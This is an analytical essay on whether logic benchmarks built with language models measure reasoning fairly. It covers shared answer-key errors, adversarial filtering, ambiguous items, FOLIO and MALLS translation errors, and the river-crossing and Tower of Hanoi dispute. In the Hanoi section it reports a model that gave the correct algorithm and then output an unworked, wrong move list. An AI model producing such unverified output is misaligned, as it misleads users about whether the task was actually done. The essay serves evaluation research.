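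Shared mistakes in the answer key are the more serious concern. LLMEval-Logic reduced the risk by combining answers from several models, much as Yuan and colleagues recommend. Yuan and colleagues' method, which also mixes questions from several models, raised the average correlation between generated and human benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. Combining answers helps remove a mistake made by one model family, but it is less effective when all three families make the same mistake. The adjudicator would normally keep the answer they agreed on, and a model from a fourth family that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

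The translators in HyperLogic can misread a rule, even though they don't write down answers from memory. A model that misreads a rule when translating an item may misread it again when answering the item directly. If the other translator makes the same mistake and the expert misses it, both models will get credit for a wrong answer.

A small share of such errors could erase one model's lead over another. On single questions in Base, Claude Opus 5 is 7.3 points ahead of Kimi K3. Suppose that a share *w* of the reference answers is wrong, and that on those questions Claude always gives the same wrong answer as the key while Kimi always gives the right one. Correcting the key would lower Claude's score by *w* and raise Kimi's by *w*, so the gap would shrink by 2*w*. An error rate of about 3.7%, or 34 of the 922 questions, would be enough to remove it. Real errors would not all follow this pattern,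 so the rate needed in practice would be higher, but a lead of this size still depends on the accuracy of the answer key.

### Building a benchmark against particular models

LLMEval-Logic calls its workflow "adversarial hardening". Research on adversarial benchmarks would lead one to expect the opposite ranking, with the models involved in construction doing worse than their rivals. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied this with 18 language models of the time and four existing benchmarks. They used each model in turn as an adversary to filter out easy questions:

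1. Take the adversary's internal representation of each question.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random parts of a training set, using these representations.
3. Remove the test questions that most classifiers answer correctly.
4. Repeat until few questions are left to remove.

The method made the benchmarks harder. On MNLI, where the solver decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80 and 90% on the full set. On the questions left after filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing would give about 33%. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary. A tested model that also served as the adversary usually fell several places and never rose.

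The same thing seems to happen when people write the questions. In two rounds of the ANLI benchmark, writers tried to find examples that would fool the model RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models Phang and colleagues tested scored at chance on these examples, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. This evidence is more limited because only a few such benchmarks existed.

Despite the word "adversarial", neither hardening pipeline requires a particular model to fail an item before keeping it. In LLMEval-Logic, an item could finish only if the verifier accepted the answers that the pipeline's models had given. Questions that confused those models would tend to drop out or end up with a wrong key, and either outcome probably favours models from the same families. The risk of an adversarial disadvantage would return if a benchmark maker kept only the rewrites that a chosen model got wrong.

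Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary's own score to measure difficulty. The second point also applies to models that are favoured because they built the answer key. A benchmark maker can report their scores, but should estimate the items' difficulty from the other models' scores.

Several tests could show whether the leading models score higher partly because they helped construct the items. The easiest is to produce a second answer key for a sample of items and rescore the existing answers. For HyperLogic, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 could make the translations, or logicians could write them without seeing the originals. If GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 kept their lead under the new key, mistakes they share with the original key would be unlikely to explain it.

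HyperLogic's records also allow a more direct check. Both translators made mistakes that the expert later corrected. One could take the questions where GPT-5.6 Sol's first translation gave a wrong answer and count how often the model gave the same wrong answer when it took the test. If it did so more often than Kimi or Grok, it repeats its own misreadings, and any that the expert missed would have raised its score.

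LLMEval's team keeps 50 Base and 36 Hard items private so that models can't memorise them. This private test set can't resolve this question, because its items went through the same pipeline and their answers came from the same families of models.

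## How can one tell a hard question from a defective one?

Accuracy may fall after an edit because the question became harder or because it became defective. A defective question may allow two readings with different answers, omit a rule that the answer depends on, or have clear text but a wrong answer key. In each case, even a solver who reasons perfectly can be marked wrong.

Each of the three edits can introduce its own kind of defect. A distractor is defective when a careful reader could reasonably let it change the answer. Suppose the editor adds to the original archive item that Ben renewed his pass at 8:30 pm, and that late renewals do not count for that evening. The editor assumes the desk closes at 8 pm, but the text never explains when a renewal becomes late. A reader could fairly conclude that Ben renewed in time and answer "Ana or Ben" instead of the answer key's "Ana".

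A branching question can be defective if one of its conditions allows an unstated exception. Suppose B2 in the branching item reads, "If Cara was in the building, the alarm was normally armed," and the question is who opened the archive if Cara was in. A solver who treats B2 as strict will answer "Cara", and one who allows for exceptions will answer "Ana or Cara".

An alias is defective when it fits two people. If B1 is about "the night archivist", and Ana and Cara both have that job, the question of who opened the archive with the alarm armed has two defensible answers, Cara if the phrase means Ana and Ana if it means Cara.

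### Two completions of one text

The reviewer prompt in *HyperLogic* requires proof of such gaps. To reject an item because its possibilities are not closed, the reviewer must either give two "legal completions" with different answers or name the missing rule and explain how it changes the answer. A legal completion fills in something the text leaves out without contradicting what it states. In the first example, "late means after 8 pm" and "late means after 9 pm" are two legal completions. The reviewer must also search the text for the supposedly missing fact, and may not reject an item for a problem that is only "possibly" there.

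A completion is different from a world. The branching archive item has two worlds with different openers, but it is not ambiguous, because "Who could have opened the archive?" covers both worlds and has one correct answer. A completion changes the set of worlds itself. If *M*<sub>1</sub> and *M*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of worlds under two completions, and *A* is the correct answer for a given set, the question is defective when

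*A*(*M*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *A*(*M*<sub>2</sub>).

The word "normally" in B2 therefore makes the question about Cara being in the building defective. It doesn't affect the question of who could have opened the archive, because the answer is "Ana or Cara" either way.

A question is defective if two reasonable completions of its text lead to different answers. Failing to find two such completions is much weaker evidence that the question is sound, because the reviewer may have missed them. Someone also has to decide which completions are reasonable. For example, the archive item never states that the clocks were right, and no text could rule out every doubt of that kind. The test also misses errors in the answer key, because a question can have exactly one correct answer and the key can list a different one.

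### What agreement is worth

A common way to check a key is to see whether two models reach the same answer independently. HyperLogic's audit provides a direct test of this, because an expert examined the two models' translations of each item into logic. Zhang and colleagues report these outcomes:

| The two translations gave | Expert's finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer | Both translations correct | 58.7% |
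| The same answer | Both needed correction | 27.0% |
| The same answer | Source text ambiguous | 14.3% |
| Different answers | One needed correction | 81.1% |

If the translators made mistakes independently, they would rarely both be wrong and agree. Suppose each is wrong on 20% of items, and two wrong translations give the same answer one time in ten. Then only 0.6% of the agreed answers would come from two wrong translations.

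The actual share is so much higher probably because the translators misread the same sentence in the same way or made mistakes that didn't affect the answer. For example, a translator might write a one-way rule as a two-way rule in an item that has the same worlds either way. The 27.0% is therefore an upper limit on how often two faulty translations agreed on a wrong answer. For the 14.3% with an ambiguous source, agreement shows only that both translators reached the same answer, not that a solver who chose another defensible reading was wrong.

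When translators disagreed, the cause was usually one translator's mistake rather than a bad question. A benchmark maker who kept only the items with agreed answers would discard many sound questions, probably including some of the hardest. Of the items kept, 41.3% would have had faulty translations or an ambiguous text.

These figures are somewhat imprecise. Zhang and colleagues give percentages without group sizes. The smallest group size that fits the first three percentages is 63, and at that size the 58.7% would have a standard error of about six points. The figures also describe the drafts, not the released key, because the expert resolved the problems before release.

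The result is more worrying for *LLMEval-Logic*, where the adjudicator normally kept an answer that the models agreed on. The verifier had answers repaired at least once in 58.9% of the 224 finished items. By default, GPT-5.4 Pro was one of the three models that answered the questions, and it also settled disagreements, verified the results and made the repairs. If it misread a question, the error could have passed every check. When GPT-5.4 Pro was later tested on the benchmark, its answers matched the key on only 68.4% of the questions. The other models may have corrected many of its mistakes, or its answers may vary a lot between attempts, but the gap is a good reason to have someone else check the key.

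Grading can also go wrong. When three models graded the same 103 answers from the Hard set, all three agreed on 93.2% of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the graders could still share blind spots.

### The errors in FOLIO

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) checked two datasets that pair English text with translations into logic. They reviewed all 275 entries in FOLIO's validation set and the first 100 in the test set of MALLS, whose sentences and translations GPT-4 wrote.

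| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translation | 42.5% | 42% |
| Ambiguous English | 17.8% | 51% |

In one MALLS entry, a vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities, but the translation reverses the condition, so that every relaxing vacation must include both. A typical ambiguous sentence has the form "an organization is non-profit if it has these properties", which may be a definition or may allow for non-profits without them.

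The 42.5% figure that Zhang and colleagues cite is easy to misread. FOLIO's entries include 73 stories of about six sentences each, and a story counts as wrong if any of its sentences is wrong. Brunello and colleagues estimate that about 82% of single sentences are correct. More importantly, a model that answers FOLIO's questions in words is graded on whether it correctly labels each conclusion true, false or uncertain, so the translations don't affect its grade. Brunello and colleagues corrected 17 of these labels, or 8.4% of the 202 conclusions.

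A perfect reasoner would therefore score about 92% on the uncorrected labels. The three frontier models in HyperLogic's comparison scored around 85% on FOLIO. If their sample had a similar error rate, wrong labels could explain at most a little over half of the 15 points they lost.

The shifts of 11 to 23 points that Zhang and colleagues also cite are for translating FOLIO's text into logic, not for answering its questions:

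| Model | Original reference (%) | Corrected reference (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 13.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 11.0 |

The faulty references hid most of the difference between the models. Gemma's lead over Qwen was 3.4 points before the correction and 15.7 after. Part of the gain may be due to the corrected list of symbols that the models also received in the corrected test.

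### The impossible river crossings

A 2025 dispute over puzzles shows how an impossible question can pass for a hard one. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle, each in a range of sizes. In one, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Accuracy on all four fell to zero as the puzzles grew, and Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning does not generalize beyond a certain complexity.

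The boat held three people in the larger crossing puzzles. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that a boat of that size cannot bring six or more pairs across under these rules. The grading program checked lists of moves, so a model that recognized the puzzle as impossible would still have scored zero.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. Two seats are enough for up to three pairs, three seats for up to five, and four seats for any number. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and four seats, but did worst on four and five pairs with three seats. A score near zero would therefore not distinguish a hard puzzle, such as five pairs with three seats, from an impossible one, such as six pairs with three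 seats.

In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the analysis to fewer than six pairs but kept their conclusion. They argue that most models already failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. This is a fair reply, because impossible puzzles cannot explain failures on solvable ones. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs, so the early failures are better evidence about the models tested than about reasoning models in general.

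The critics also objected to the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs. A puzzle with *n* disks takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, and the models had to list them all. For 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens by Lawsen's estimate of ten per move, but the output limit was 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time and still found failures at around eight disks, so the length of the answer does not fully explain them.

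Reading the replies also showed that a model can score zero for not carrying out a procedure it could state. *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, an essay from June 2025, describes its author repeating the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From nine disks up, the model replied that listing the moves would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then wrote out a wrong list without working through it. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials.

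### Does reading belong to the skill?

Whether writing out thousands of moves should count depends on what the test is for. In educational testing, a test's construct is the skill it is meant to measure, and difficulty from any other source is construct-irrelevant. If a child can multiply but fails a word problem because of an unfamiliar word, the result underestimates the child's arithmetic. Such a question can be unambiguous and have a correct answer key, so checking for ambiguities or key errors won't reveal the problem.

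The main dispute about hardened logic items is whether they should test reading as well as logic. Zhang and colleagues have in mind contract review, regulatory compliance and clinical guidelines, where the rules are written in prose. They also argue that models struggle to identify the logical relations in a text well before the logic itself becomes too complex. On this view, a benchmark that removed the reading would leave out much of the skill these tasks require.

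The objection is that a score for "logical reasoning" shouldn't change much when the logic stays the same. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote clauses as narrative paragraphs. A score that changes this much with the style of the text is a poor measure of whether a model can compare cases. A benchmark maker can serve both purposes by testing each item twice, once as prose and once with its rules in a short, plain list. The gap between the two scores would show how much of the difficulty comes from reading.

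Length is harder to defend as part of the skill being tested. Working with a long contract includes finding the relevant clause, so extra text is reasonable if it contains rules that the solver has to find and apply. But length also makes output limits a factor, and these lowered GLM-5.3's score on HyperLogic-Base by many points. An editor can also add length without adding any reasoning.

Trick wording is the least defensible way to make a question hard. Some traps are legitimate. For example, a careful reader should notice whether the text says "if" or "only if", because the two have different meanings. But the *LLMEval-Logic* questions that depended on the meaning of "unlocked" and "possible to conclude" penalized models for taking the words in what seems a natural sense. A reasonable standard is that a second, careful reading should leave only one defensible answer.

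### Reasons, experts and human solvers

One easy remedy is to write down the rule that defeats each distractor. A distractor with no such rule may be defective. The editor is the wrong person to judge whether the rule is sufficient, though. In the example with Ben's 8:30 pm renewal, the editor would cite "late renewals do not count" and consider it settled. Someone who has to apply the rule without knowing the answer is more likely to notice that it has no cut-off time.

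Expert review catches more kinds of defect, but a claim that people have checked a dataset is weak evidence of quality by itself. The MALLS test set was released as human-checked, yet 42 of the 100 translations that Brunello and colleagues examined were wrong. Experts also disagree about what counts as a defect. In the same study, the two reviewers, both with mathematical training, disagreed before discussing their decisions on whether the English was ambiguous for 10.2% of the FOLIO entries and 13% of the MALLS entries. It would help if reviewers answered each question before seeing the reference answer, which can make one reading seem like the only one.

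Models can help decide which entries experts should check first. Brunello and colleagues used Gemma to assess each translation, then simulated a reviewer who started with those rated doubtful. The reviewer brought FOLIO to 90% accuracy after checking about 20% of the entries, compared with 76% when checking in random order. The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, so real savings would be smaller.

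The FOLIO translations that Gemma approved were correct more than 97% of the time. In HyperLogic, when the two translations agreed on the answer, both were correct only 58.7% of the time. The most likely reason is that HyperLogic items are longer. Most FOLIO entries are single sentences, while a HyperLogic item has thousands of characters of linked rules, and misreading one rule makes the translation wrong. The FOLIO figure therefore shouldn't be expected to hold for hardened items.

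The most direct check is to have people solve the items with as much time as they need. If several people reach the reference answer independently, the text almost certainly contains enough information to find it. Failure is harder to interpret, because people get tired and make slips. When someone misses the reference answer, the benchmark maker can show them the reference reasoning. Someone who made a slip will usually recognize it, while someone who read the text differently can point to the words that allow their reading. This works less well with a language model, which may accept the reference reasoning even when its own answer was right.

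Zhang and colleagues did not test human solvers on HyperLogic. The closest human results are the volunteers' high scores on LogiHard, but LogiHard's edit added no distractors, branches or aliases.

Testing HyperLogic-Hard on people would take a lot of work, because the texts are long and some answers are so large that people would need to write programs, as the models did. But even a small sample would be useful. If 10% of the items were defective, a random sample of 30 would include at least one defective item 96% of the time.
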